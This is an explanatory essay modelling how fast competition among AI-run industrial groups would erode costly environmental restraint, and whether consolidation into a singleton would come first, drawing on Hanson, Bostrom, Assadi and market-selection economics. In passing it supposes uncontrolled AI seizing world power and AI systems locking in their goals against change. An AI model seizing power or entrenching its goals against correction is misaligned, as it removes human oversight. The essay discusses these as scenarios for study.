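# Would AI economies consolidate before competition removed environmental restraint?

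## What it means for AI actors to compete and to consolidate

A multipolar AI economy is one run largely by AI systems, in which many firms and states hold power and none controls the rest. Writers on the long-term future disagree about what would happen to costly good behaviour in such an economy. Some expect competition to erode it, because those who bear its costs grow more slowly than those who do not. Others expect the competition to end early, because mergers, conquest, runaway growth or government leave a few powers in charge. Both processes could happen at once, in which case the outcome depends largely on which finishes first. The good behaviour considered here is environmental restraint, which means limiting the damage industry does to the air, water, soil and climate that humans need and machines mostly do not.

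### Ten industrial groups

Suppose AI systems run ten industrial groups of equal size, each with mines, power plants, chip factories and robot factories. Five groups spend part of their surplus on scrubbing exhaust, treating waste water and limiting waste heat. The other five spend their whole surplus on expansion. If the clean-up lowers a careful group's growth rate by a tenth, it doubles in size nine times while a careless group doubles ten times. Each careful group is then 512 times its original size, and nobody has attacked it, but the careful five's share of total output has fallen from half to a third. Their share keeps falling, and at some point their clean-up stops making any difference to the atmosphere.

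In another version of the story, well before the ten doublings are over, two groups merge, another buys a competitor, and one finds a better way to build robots and comes to produce more than half of all output. One or two groups then control nearly everything. Whoever runs them can clean up without a rival gaining ground in the meantime, though they may not want to.

An *actor* is a firm, state or AI system that decides for itself how to use its resources. The number of actors is therefore the number of independent decision-makers, not the number of companies. AI actors may be hard to count, because Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, raised the possibility that AI systems will merge outright and pursue a joint set of goals where humans would have traded. *Restraint* means giving up some growth to limit damage to the environment that humans need. The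 *restraint cost* (c) is the fraction of its growth rate that an actor loses by restraining itself, so c is 0.1 for the five careful groups. *Selection* is a change in the mix of actors because some kinds grow or survive better than others. It can happen without any actor changing its behavior, and in the example all five careful groups stay careful to the end. *Consolidation* is a fall in the number of actors, by any route. The extreme case is a *singleton*, a world with one decision-maker at the top.

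### Doublings as a clock

*Doublings*, or twofold increases in the size of the economy, are a better measure of this competition than calendar years. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. As long as restraint reduces growth by the same fraction, the careful groups lose the same share over ten doublings whether those take two centuries or ten weeks.

Consolidation sometimes also happens over some number of economic doublings, as when one group outgrows all the others. Politics does not obviously speed up with growth in this way. Five years of treaty negotiations span about a fifth of a doubling at 3% annual growth, but sixty doublings in an economy that doubles every month, though AI negotiators might be faster.

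Some people expect doublings that short because automation could remove the limits that human labour places on growth. Economies that depend on human workers grow slowly in part because a worker takes about two decades to raise and train, and extra machines without extra workers add less and less. If AI and robots did all the work, factories could produce the labour too, and growth would be limited by how long an industrial system takes to build a copy of itself.

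Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast the whole economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Binder discussed this method in an interview with the research organisation Forethought. *The industrial explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives a similar pace for robot factories that use existing physical technology. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling every week, which is much more speculative. All of these figures assume full automation. If the annual figure is right, the slide from half to a third in the example would take about ten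 years.

### Hanson's frontier

The worry about selection is older than the present AI industry, and an important early version of it concerned space travel. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted to replace astronomers' guesses about alien societies with some economics. Colonists in Hanson's model land at an "oasis", such as a star system, grow there for a while, and then spend what they have built up on launching seeds towards further oases. Nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier, so whoever lands first keeps the place. The number of surviving seeds per colony, G, comes out as

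G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, less the fixed cost of a launching facility, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip. If each generation covers a distance x in a time T, the frontier moves at a speed x/T, and Hanson showed that the colonists at the very edge must be those who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or above.

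If the colonies at the edge multiplied at every step, with G greater than 1, some of them could give up a little of that multiplication to leave earlier or fly further, and so pull ahead. Their descendants would then be the edge. The process stops only at G = 1, when just one of all the seeds from an oasis survives to settle another and there is no surplus left to trade for speed. No one has to conquer the colonists who stay behind to build something lasting, because the front reaches the resources before they do. Hanson compared the result to a "wildfire" that leaves charcoal and ash behind it.

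Hanson stated that his argument requires colonists' values to vary or be able to change, colonies to be free to act on them, and the colonization wave to have travelled long enough for selection to determine what happens at its edge. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the last assumption. It pointed out that settlers in Hanson's model make short hops, so many generations pass and selection has many chances to act. With long jumps there are few generations, and internal competition might have a different outcome.

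The size of the advantage matters as much as the number of generations. Carl Shulman, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagined one civilisation that fills star systems with happy people and a neighbour, the Locusts, that cares only about expanding, and asked how much of an advantage the Locusts would have. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier*, also allowed that selection need not decide the outcome, which he made depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

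### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied the argument about the frontier to society at home. The essay is about uploads, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, uploads gradually hand over their mental work to specialised modules, because that is efficient, until nobody conscious remains. In another, minds that do nothing but drudgery outcompete all those that make room for love, play or art. Bostrom called the minds that keep these things "eudaemonic", and they correspond to the five careful groups in the example above.

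Bostrom noted that being outcompeted can mean dying out, but it can also mean surviving in undiminished numbers with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Even the second outcome is enough to harm the environment, because five groups that don't pollute cannot keep a planet habitable if they produce 1% of output and the other 99% comes from polluters.

Bostrom thinks we cannot prevent ruthless types from arising, since some people alive now would copy themselves and give up leisure if it paid. The remaining option is to change what pays, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. But a country that does this alone puts itself at a disadvantage to countries that do not, and selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. Similarly, a careful industrial group that taxes its own dirty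 divisions makes its overall mix cleaner but loses ground to other groups.

Bostrom noted that the "long run" in which selection wins may be short, because uploads could double their population in days or less. He added that actors who foresee defeat may drop their scruples long before anyone overtakes them, so a careful group could turn careless as soon as it predicts that its share will fall. Bostrom also described how a struggle might end in consolidation without wiping out the eudaemonic side. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, some eudaemonic ones might bargain their way into the winning coalition and keep their security for good. Bostrom thought this way of reaching a singleton had serious drawbacks, but consolidation would come in time to preserve some eudaemonic minds.

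*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. Most later writers use this definition. It covers more than world governments. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship would qualify, but so would a powerful enough AI system, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. One or two giant groups among several armed states would not qualify. Millidge, in a talk, describes the gap as the difference between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody".

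Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he gave no date. He also did not claim it would be a good one. If a singleton goes bad, there is no neighbour to overtake it or take in its refugees.

### Assadi's three conditions

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) turned these concerns into a simple model. Assadi calls the feared outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, but farming fed more people per acre, and larger groups won more fights over land. After several thousand years nearly everyone farmed, although nobody had chosen that result.

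Assadi names three things that could stop such a process. A world government could ban the practices that win. Under strong multilateral coordination, states or firms could do the same by agreement, as they did with the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. Or defence could have so strong an advantage over attack that a community can ignore its competitors, as the Andaman islanders could before ships reached them. If all three are missing, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future, which yields a lower bound on its probability (the bar means "given"):

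P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | no world government and no strong coordination)

It is only a lower bound because a world government might exist and still let competition run. Assadi deliberately doesn't argue for a particular estimate, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of no world government is 0.6, the chance of no strong coordination given that is 0.5, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both is 0.7. The product is 0.21, so someone with these beliefs should give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance. Assadi adds a correction for the chance that humans die out or uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If that chance is 10%, the bound falls to about 19%. (An AI system that seized the whole world would itself be a singleton, so part of this correction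 covers another form of consolidation.) To get the product below 1%, one needs to be about 80% confident in each of world government, strong coordination and strong defensive advantage, assuming the earlier ones fail. That means being about 99% sure that at least one of the three will hold.

The model needs some adjusting for the environment, because a strong defence lets a careful group ignore its rivals' growth but not their pollution. In the example, the defensive case accounts for 9 percentage points of probability (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3), and some of that should count towards bad outcomes if careless groups keep growing behind their own defences.

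Coordination can also fail when some parties gain nothing from it, a problem Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes from an arms race in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. In an arms race, every party would prefer a slower race, so a deal can benefit them all, but a party that wants growth for its own sake gains nothing from slowing down. If the careless groups answer to people who breathe the air, all ten groups can benefit from a deal. If they answer only to AI systems that don't need air, the five careful groups must pay them or force them to show restraint.

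Carlsmith also discussed a reply on behalf of careful actors, the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is the idea that they can copy whatever ruthless actors do for now and spend the gains on better things later. This plan fits badly with environmental restraint, because if a group pollutes freely for thirty doublings and means to clean up afterwards, humans may not survive until the cleanup.

Assadi discusses whether the three conditions will arise but mentions when mainly in passing, for example in remarking that modern technology has changed too fast for selection to sweep through the institutions suited to any one stage of it. The date can matter as much as the probability. Suppose a world government with the power to limit pollution were certain to arrive, so that Assadi's product is zero. If it comes after the careless groups have doubled ten times, the careful five still hold a third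 of output and have a strong influence on its rules. If it comes after fifty doublings, they hold about 3%. Assadi grants that competition can change what actors value before anyone can stop it, and a government founded that late would mostly represent groups that never paid for restraint.

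## How many doublings selection needs to remove restraint

The figures for the five careful groups, a third of output after ten doublings and about 3% after fifty, come from a short calculation. It assumes that growth is steady and that actors never change sides, and it ignores luck and imitation, which can make real selection slower or faster. Given how much restraint slows growth, the calculation also gives an erosion time, the number of doublings selection takes to cut the restrained actors' share to a stated level. Physics gives a rough count of the doublings available.

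### The formula

Suppose unrestrained actors grow at a steady rate g and restrained actors at (1 − c)g. If the two camps start with outputs U and R, then after a time t:

unrestrained output = U × e^(gt)

restrained output = R × e^((1 − c)gt)

Dividing the second by the first gives the odds of restrained to unrestrained output, (R/U) × e^(−cgt). The unrestrained camp doubles every 0.693/g years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), so n doublings take 0.693n/g years. Substituting that for t makes g cancel:

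odds after n doublings = (R/U) × 2^(−cn)

The odds therefore halve every 1/c doublings, which is every ten doublings if restraint costs 10% of growth and every hundred if it costs 1%. To turn odds into a share, divide them by one plus themselves, so that odds of 1/2 mean a share of one third. Rearranging the formula gives the erosion time:

erosion time = (1/c) × log₂(starting odds ÷ final odds)

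When the restrained share falls from half the economy to 1%, its odds fall from 1 to 1/99. Since 99 is about 2^6.63, the erosion time is 6.63/c.

| Restraint cost (c) | Doublings from half to one third | Doublings from half to 10% | Doublings from half to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 317 | 663 |
| 5% | 20 | 63 | 133 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 11 | 22 |

These are doublings of the unrestrained camp. The whole economy grows more slowly, but it falls less than one doubling behind in total if the camps start at equal size.

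The decline is fastest when restrained and unrestrained actors hold equal shares of the economy. With c at 10%, restrained actors who hold half the economy lose about 1.7 percentage points of it in the next doubling, while those who hold 5% lose about 0.3. A small group of defectors from a nearly universal agreement would take a long time to win by growth alone. If they start with 1% of the economy and c is 10%, they need 66 doublings to reach half and another 66 to reduce the restrained actors' share to 1%.

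### Faster growth and the calendar

Because g cancels, faster growth shortens the time selection takes without changing the number of doublings. With c at 10%, the restrained camp's share falls from half to 1% in roughly 1,500 years if the economy grows by 3% a year, 66 years if it doubles annually, and five and a half years if it doubles monthly. The result also holds when growth is unsteady, provided both camps speed up together. Superexponential growth, in which the rate rises as the economy gets larger, changes the result only if the larger camp gets a faster rate than the smaller one.

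The cancellation depends on restraint reducing growth by a constant fraction. That is a natural assumption if actors grow by reinvesting their output and pay for restraint out of the same funds, since an actor that diverts a tenth of its investment then grows a tenth more slowly, however fast the economy is growing.

The result is different if restraint takes a fixed amount off growth or adds a fixed delay. Suppose restraint always took 0.3 percentage points off annual growth. At 3% growth, c would be 10%. In an economy that doubles every year, c would be only about 0.4%, and the slide to 1% would need about 1,500 doublings. The slide would therefore take about 1,500 years in both economies. A fixed delay takes a larger share of growth as the economy speeds up. If careful actors wait a month for an environmental survey before they build each new generation of factories, they lose about a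 third of 1% of their growth when a generation takes 23 years, 8% when it takes a year, and 50% when it takes a month. Any other restraint that runs on human or ecological time, such as watching a river for a season before building on it, also takes a larger share as growth speeds up.

### From 20 terawatts to the Sun

No economy can double 663 times, and energy use shows roughly how far short it would fall. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports a higher total from the International Energy Agency (IEA), 655 exajoules, or about 21 terawatts. The two totals differ by about an eighth of a doubling, so 20 terawatts is close enough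 for a starting point.

For sunlight, the International Astronomical Union adopted standard values in 2015, which Prša, Harmanec and colleagues (2016), in *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities*, explained. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at Earth's distance, Earth's radius at the equator is 6,378 km, and the Sun puts out 3.828 × 10^26 watts in total. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with its own radius, so it receives

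1,361 × π × (6.378 × 10^6)² ≈ 1.74 × 10^17 watts

or about 174,000 terawatts. Energy Education's *Earth's energy flow* has the same figure. The entry in a Harvard database, BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*, has 175,000 because it starts from an older value for the strength of sunlight.

Growing from the present 20 terawatts of energy use to the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth is a factor of 8,700, or about 13 doublings. Clouds and the surface reflect some of that sunlight, and matching the roughly 120,000 terawatts that Earth absorbs would take 12.6 doublings. The Sun's whole output is 19 trillion times present energy use, or about 44 doublings. Collecting all of it would take something like a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun.

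The next table starts both camps at half the economy and shows the restrained share at each limit.

| Restraint cost (c) | Restrained share after 13 doublings (all sunlight reaching Earth) | Restrained share after 44 doublings (the Sun's whole output) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 42% |
| 5% | 39% | 18% |
| 10% | 29% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.01% |

If restraint slows growth by 1%, selection barely reduces the restrained actors' share before energy runs out. To shrink that share from half to 1% within the 13 doublings available on Earth, restraint would have to slow growth by about half. Within the Sun's 44 doublings, it would have to slow growth by about 15%. So on Earth alone, selection by growth can make restrained actors a minority, but it can't come close to eliminating them unless restraint slows growth drastically.

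This outcome is worse for the environment than for the restrained actors. With c at 10%, the restrained camp ends the 13 doublings more than three thousand times its original size, and it may have significant political influence. But the unrestrained camp has grown about eight thousand times, and well before the end its pollution has probably passed the damage threshold, the level of industrial activity at which the environment stops supporting humans. After fewer than seven doublings, an economy would be using 1% of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

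How soon growth reaches these limits depends on its pace. The 31 doublings between Earth's sunlight and the Sun's whole output would take about seven centuries at 3% a year. In the discussion under the online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant cites a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that estimated it would take about 36 years to build a Dyson swarm out of Mercury. The participant thought the paper left out what it would take to refine the materials, but also that some of its construction times were too long for an economy with advanced AI. The restrained actors lose the same share at either pace.

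### What efficiency adds

The count so far assumes that output rises in proportion to energy use, but economies also get more out of each joule over time. Over the past 75 years, energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute. That is 2.6 doublings of energy and 3.8 of output, so efficiency and the shift towards services and other things that need little energy accounted for the other 1.2. They accounted for a larger share of growth in 2025, when world output rose by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

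If the 75-year ratio held up to both limits, there would be about 19 doublings instead of 13 before Earth's limit and about 65 instead of 44 before the Sun's. With c at 10%, the restrained share would be about 21% at Earth's limit and 1% at the Sun's. Efficiency could therefore give selection enough doublings to remove restraint even at a moderate c.

The ratio seems unlikely to hold for that long, because output per unit of energy would have to rise about two-million-fold. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember says the world currently wastes two thirds of its energy supply as heat. Ending all of that waste would triple useful energy, or only 1.6 doublings. Smelting metal and lifting loads have minimum energy needs that no invention can lower. The rest of the increase would have to come from products whose value grows while their energy use does not, such as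 software, designs and better organisation, and nobody knows how long that growth could continue.

Restrained actors also might not lose ground during those extra doublings. A rule against dumping waste in rivers slows down a steelworks, but it does little to slow down the people or AI systems designing a better one. If c varies, the exponent cn in the formula becomes the sum of the values of c for each doubling. If restraint slows growth by 10% during the 13 doublings that come from energy and not at all during the six that come from better designs, restrained actors end up with 29%, the same as if only the 13 had happened.

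### When growth stops

Growth could end because the economy hits one of these limits or because technology stagnates. Selection can continue after that, since actors still compete for a fixed stock of machines, land and energy. Its speed then depends on how fast capital and territory change hands.

In a simple case, the total stock of capital is fixed, and actors bid against each other for the materials and energy to replace what wears out. Unrestrained actors spend their whole budget on bids, while restrained actors spend a fraction c of theirs on the environment. Each time the whole stock turns over, the ratio of restrained to unrestrained capital falls by a factor of 1 − c. With c at 10%, the restrained share falls from half of the stock to 1% in about 44 turnovers, and with c at 1% it takes about 460. Those 44 turnovers take nearly nine centuries if machines last 20 years, but 44 years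 if an AI-run economy rebuilds its plants every year.

Land and sunlight don't wear out, so they change hands only if somebody sells, goes bankrupt, dies or loses a war. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems need not age and could use digital error correction to preserve their goals. Such owners may keep their territory for a very long time. If defence is also strong, selection nearly stops and the restrained actors keep whatever share they had when growth ended. But a war could transfer more territory in a year than trade does in a century.

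While the economy grows, careful actors can lose share and still get bigger, but once it stops growing, losing share means losing machines or land. They may also have less to spend on restraint. Assadi argues that if there is any limit to the wealth that a fixed stock of resources can yield, growth in income per head must eventually stop, and population growth might then bring incomes down to subsistence. An actor at subsistence would have little surplus to spend on things it values, and could keep the air clean only by spending less on maintaining its own machines.

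Turnovers also have no limit comparable to the 44 doublings. The Sun will shine for billions of years, so if capital keeps changing hands, even a restraint cost of 1% is eventually enough for selection to remove restraint. If the doublings run out before selection removes restraint, the world has gained time, but it still needs something to stop the slower selection through turnover.

### What makes restraint cheap or expensive

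Nobody has measured c for an AI economy, but it depends on how much of its output the economy could invest and how much of that it diverts to the environment. If an economy could invest 20% of its output but spends 2% of output on the environment, c is 10%. An automated economy with few people to feed might be able to invest 80%, and diverting the same 2% would then take away only 2.5% of its growth. If actors fund restraint by consuming less rather than investing less, c is close to zero.

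Technology can lower c further. Renewables, mostly solar power, were the largest source of growth in world energy supply in 2025. The consultancy Kearney, in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review, attributed this mainly to better economics and simpler projects. An actor that avoids carbon emissions by building solar farms may lose little growth or even gain some. Cheap clean power has also begun to displace fossil fuels in electricity generation, where the IEA found that fossil output fell slightly in 2025. But total fossil fuel use rose to a record that year, and the Energy Institute put its share of world energy supply at 86%. Solar farms also take up land that people or wildlife might need, so restraint about land could still slow an actor's growth even after restraint about carbon no longer does.

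Restraint slows growth most when it rules out something that growth requires. A reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values would spread furthest through space, compared full technological development to a mountain summit. A civilisation that refuses one path on principle can take another if there are many, but it never reaches the summit if the only path includes a step it finds abhorrent. Similarly, if an actor refuses to strip-mine and has no other way to get enough metal for its robots, c could be close to 100% for a while.

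### Shulman's patient colonists

Carl Shulman made the best-known argument that good values are only a slight disadvantage in a race. In 2012 he compared the Locusts with their neighbours the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy people. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they got to the farthest galaxies they could reach, and only then turn resources into good lives.

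In the meantime, an instruction to do that later slows them down. Each self-replicating probe must already carry an AI system and a vast library of technical and astronomical data, and Shulman guessed that the extra instruction might increase this store by one part in a billion. The engines, shielding and factory equipment could weigh far more than the data, so he put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light-year, which is much less than the effect of meteorite strikes or uneven distances between stars. If restraint reduced growth by one trillionth in the formula above, the restrained share would take more than six trillion doublings to fall from half to 1%.

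Shulman granted that any penalty would be fatal if unclaimed resources were unlimited, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the length of the race, much as energy limits the number of doublings. He also thought that error correction during copying could keep the probes' goals from mutating. He expected that burning whole star systems for a little extra speed would stop being worthwhile as the reachable universe filled up, and that the Eudaimonians would then stop doing it.

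*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this argument "far from unassailable", but accepts that many value systems would have reason to colonise first and pursue their other aims later. It predicts much stronger selection among groups within one civilisation than between separate civilisations like Shulman's two, and suggests that advanced AI could make selection particularly fast. One reader replied that strong selection needs many diverse agents competing over a long period, and that selection pressure is fairly weak at present.

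Applied to the environment, the argument has the same weakness as the strategy-stealing assumption, because people who need clean air cannot wait until the end of the race. The frontier settlers in Hanson's 2008 essay who want "minimal disturbance and sustainable development" have a similar problem, because their preferences would put them at a disadvantage at every stop.

But Shulman's argument may become more relevant once industry has moved into space. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an actor that can build collectors anywhere around the Sun gives up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Restraint might slow growth by 10% during the 13 doublings on Earth and by practically nothing during the 31 that follow. The restrained actors would then hold about 29% of the economy when it reached the Sun's full output, instead of the 4.5% they would hold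 if the 10% slowdown had lasted throughout. They would still face the full slowdown while industry and people shared a planet.

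## Why real selection runs slower or faster than the arithmetic

Real growth rates, unlike the steady ones in the erosion formula, vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to the environment, so a careful group can stay ahead of a careless one for decades by luck. Restraint can also disappear without any doublings, because a board may drop it after one bad year. Most of the evidence on how fast competition removes a handicap comes from economists' models of whether people who trade on wrong beliefs in financial markets eventually lose their money.

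### Luck

Take one restrained and one unrestrained actor of equal size. Restraint lowers yearly growth by d, which is the restraint cost times the growth rate. The gap between the two growth rates averages d but fluctuates, with a yearly spread (standard deviation) of s. After t years, restraint has set the careful actor back by d × t on a logarithmic scale. Luck has shifted the gap by roughly s × √t in one direction or the other, since good and bad years partly cancel. The two effects are equal when

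t = (s/d)²

and until then luck has more influence than restraint on who is ahead.

In an economy that doubles every year, the growth rate g is 0.693. If restraint lowers an actor's growth rate by a share c of 5%, the actor grows more slowly than an unrestrained rival by a gap d of about 0.035 a year. If luck typically shifts their relative size by an amount s of 30% in a year, the effect of restraint takes about 75 years to match the effect of luck. Without luck, a careful actor that starts at the same size as its rival would be half the rival's size after 20 years. With luck, it still has about a 30% chance of being the larger of the two after 20 years, and a 16% chance after 75. The 30% spread is a round number for illustration, and nobody knows how erratic growth would be among AI-run industrial groups.

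Even with luck, the median odds still halve every 20 years. But individual histories vary widely around the median, and in some of them the restrained actor disappears much sooner than the arithmetic suggests.

The number of actors makes a big difference. Suppose each actor's own growth has a yearly spread of 30% and their luck is independent. The wait is then 150 years for one actor against one, 30 years for five against five, and about a year and a half for a hundred against a hundred, because the members' good and bad years average out. So a 5% handicap shows up quickly in a crowded economy and hardly at all in one with a handful of actors. (The averaging also weakens over time, because a few lucky members grow much larger than the rest and the camp's fortunes come to depend on them.)

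The original pair doubles every year, so 75 years means 75 doublings, and only about 13 are available on Earth. To outweigh luck within 13 doublings, c would have to be about 12%. If growth slowed to 3% a year while the spread stayed at 30%, a c of 5% would take 40,000 years to outweigh luck. This may partly explain why costly habits last so long in the present economy.

Luck alone also concentrates the economy. Even if restraint cost nothing, there would be about a one-in-three chance that after 75 years one member of the pair was more than 13 times as large as the other. In half of those cases, the larger one would be the restrained one.

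### Traders with a handicap

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether markets drive out people who make costly mistakes. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the idea to a dispute over whether managers know enough to maximise profit. Milton Friedman and others replied that it didn't matter, because firms that happened to act like profit maximisers would prosper and expand while the rest lost resources. By the same reasoning, a firm that gives up profit to keep a river clean can last only if someone outside the firm keeps paying for the lost profit.

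Selection can also work against firms that maximise profit. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms maximise their expected dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Such firms almost surely fail in the end, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. If newcomers are diverse enough, practically all the firms that survive for a long time did not maximise profit. This helps restrained actors only if they are also cautious in some other way, such as holding reserves, because a firm can't draw on clean air in a bad year.

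*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock, one bond and three trading strategies. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of the stock's value, trend followers bet that recent price movements will continue, and noise traders trade mostly at random. Each strategy's wealth rises and falls with its returns, so selection in the simulation works through wealth, without imitation.

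Averaged over many runs, the strategies drift towards a mix in which all three earn about 2% a year. In single runs, chance outweighs this drift. After 200 simulated years, the shares were often more than 20% away from that mix, and some large shifts took more than a century. Scholl and colleagues explain this with essentially the same formula as the one above. Investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the spread of returns. If buying and holding shares has a ratio of 0.5 and a better strategy has 0.6, it would take about 400 years for the difference to reach two standard deviations, since (2/0.1)² = 400.

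One experiment varied how strongly wealth responds to returns, from a tenth of the normal response to three times as much, and the speed of convergence stayed roughly the same. This makes sense if luck determines the speed, because a stronger response multiplies s and d by the same number and leaves s/d unchanged. In the industrial case, if outside investors tripled the response by putting money into the fastest-growing groups, the odds would halve in about 7 doublings instead of 20, but the effect of restraint would still take 75 doublings to stand out from luck.

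Each strategy in the simulation also earned less as more wealth followed it. In industry, the advantage of careless groups could likewise shrink as they grew if they all wanted the same cheap ore and power. It might not shrink much, since the careful groups want ore too.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who are wrong about how fast the economy grows. Those with the same preferences as everyone else eventually lose out, but with realistic numbers in the model the process is "excessively slow". The more important result for restraint is that survival depends on an index combining the accuracy of an investor's beliefs with patience and attitude to risk, so if preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market.

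Selection acts on an actor's overall growth, so a small advantage elsewhere, such as owners who consume less, can offset the growth lost to environmental restraint. But groups without restraint can also save more, and in the very long run the fastest grower would be one that saves everything it can and spends nothing on the environment.

In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield, 2003), two traders start with equal wealth, but only one knows the odds. If both are fairly averse to risk, a moderately over-optimistic trader ends up with almost all the wealth, because the well-informed one is too cautious to hold the portfolio that grows fastest. A very pessimistic trader does badly. In the paper's example, the economy grows by 12% a year and the pessimist expects it to shrink by about 1%. On the most likely path, the pessimist's wealth falls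 to about 0.5% of the other trader's in 20 years.

That is fast, but the error is enormous. In the version of the model behind this example, the speed of the decline rises with the square of the error. The pessimist's relative wealth halves about every 2.7 years, while a trader whose error was a tenth as large would take about 267 years to lose half. The loss from restraint is proportional to c, so reducing c to a tenth makes restraint take only ten times as long to disappear. But c may itself rise with roughly the square of the restraint when restraint is mild. A factory that already runs at its most profitable level of smoke loses almost nothing from a small first cut, and doubling a small cut roughly quadruples the loss. Mild restraint could therefore reduce profits very little, though it might not be enough to protect the environment.

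*Market Selection* (2009), by the same four economists, shows that traders who forecast badly lose out in the long run if the economy's total resources have an upper limit, or if there is a limit to how averse to risk people can become. If neither limit holds, they can keep a share of consumption indefinitely, in one case an equal share. Traders lose money by betting on what they disagree about, and very cautious traders bet little, so being wrong costs them little. An industrial group that pays for clean-up can't limit its losses this way, because it pays every year whether or not it bets against its rivals. In this respect the market models make a handicap look easier to survive than it would be for industrial groups.

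*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) extends the theory to traders who change their investment rules as they learn from their experience in the market, not by copying each other. The paper also deals with wealth. Prices and the size of the economy drop out when one compares two traders' wealth, much as g dropped out of the erosion formula.

These studies all use models. Scholl and colleagues and Yan chose numbers to resemble real markets, but none of the studies followed real industrial firms over decades to see whether the clean ones shrank.

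### New technology and new owners

In biology, a "selective sweep" happens when one variant replaces all the others. Assadi argues that selection among institutions often stops short of this because technology now changes so quickly that those best suited to one stage have no time to spread worldwide before a new stage favours different ones. This may explain why practices that look like competitive handicaps are so common. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, an example Assadi admits is controversial. Assadi thinks choice and mimicry shape the modern world more than selection does, but warns that this may not last if technological change slows down.

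The argument is stronger for particular practices than for a general willingness to pay for the environment. Once solar power is cheap, a careful group no longer pays extra to avoid coal, but it still pays to spare land. If the same groups pay at each stage while the others refuse, new technology changes what restraint requires, but selection against restraint continues.

The number of doublings between one stage and the next also matters. At 3% growth, a lot of new technology arrives during each doubling. But robot factories might copy an existing design many times before anyone replaced it, roughly as *The industrial explosion* describes. Fast growth could therefore bring back the uninterrupted selection that Assadi associates with slow technology.

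Changes of ownership also interrupt selection. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market in which people die and new ones enter. Selection, measured by wealth, can fail in this market because traders with accurate beliefs die before their accuracy pays off, and the people who set prices are those who were right in the past.

New owners can slow selection against restraint. Suppose they take over a twentieth of all capital in each doubling, and half of them are restrained. With c at 10%, the restrained share falls from half and levels off at about 24%. This effect disappears if AI owners keep their capital indefinitely.

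### Exact copies

Companies are hard to copy. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why one superb company had not cloned itself fifty years ago and driven the rest out of business. Branwen's answer is that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied. The owner of a company staffed entirely by AI systems could copy its best engineer, a whole team that works well together, or the management. Patel expects such firms to undergo selection "at unprecedented speed", but gives only a 25% chance that his essay is roughly right about how they will work.

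Selection needs inheritance as well as unequal growth. Suppose one twentieth of each camp's capital changes policy by accident in every doubling, perhaps because a new manager has different views or a subsidiary never picks up the parent's habits. With c at 10%, the restrained share settles at about 34%, where accidental gains balance the losses from slower growth. If only a thousandth changes policy in each doubling, the share falls to about 1.4%. Exact copying on its own can make real selection as fast as the erosion formula predicts, but not faster.

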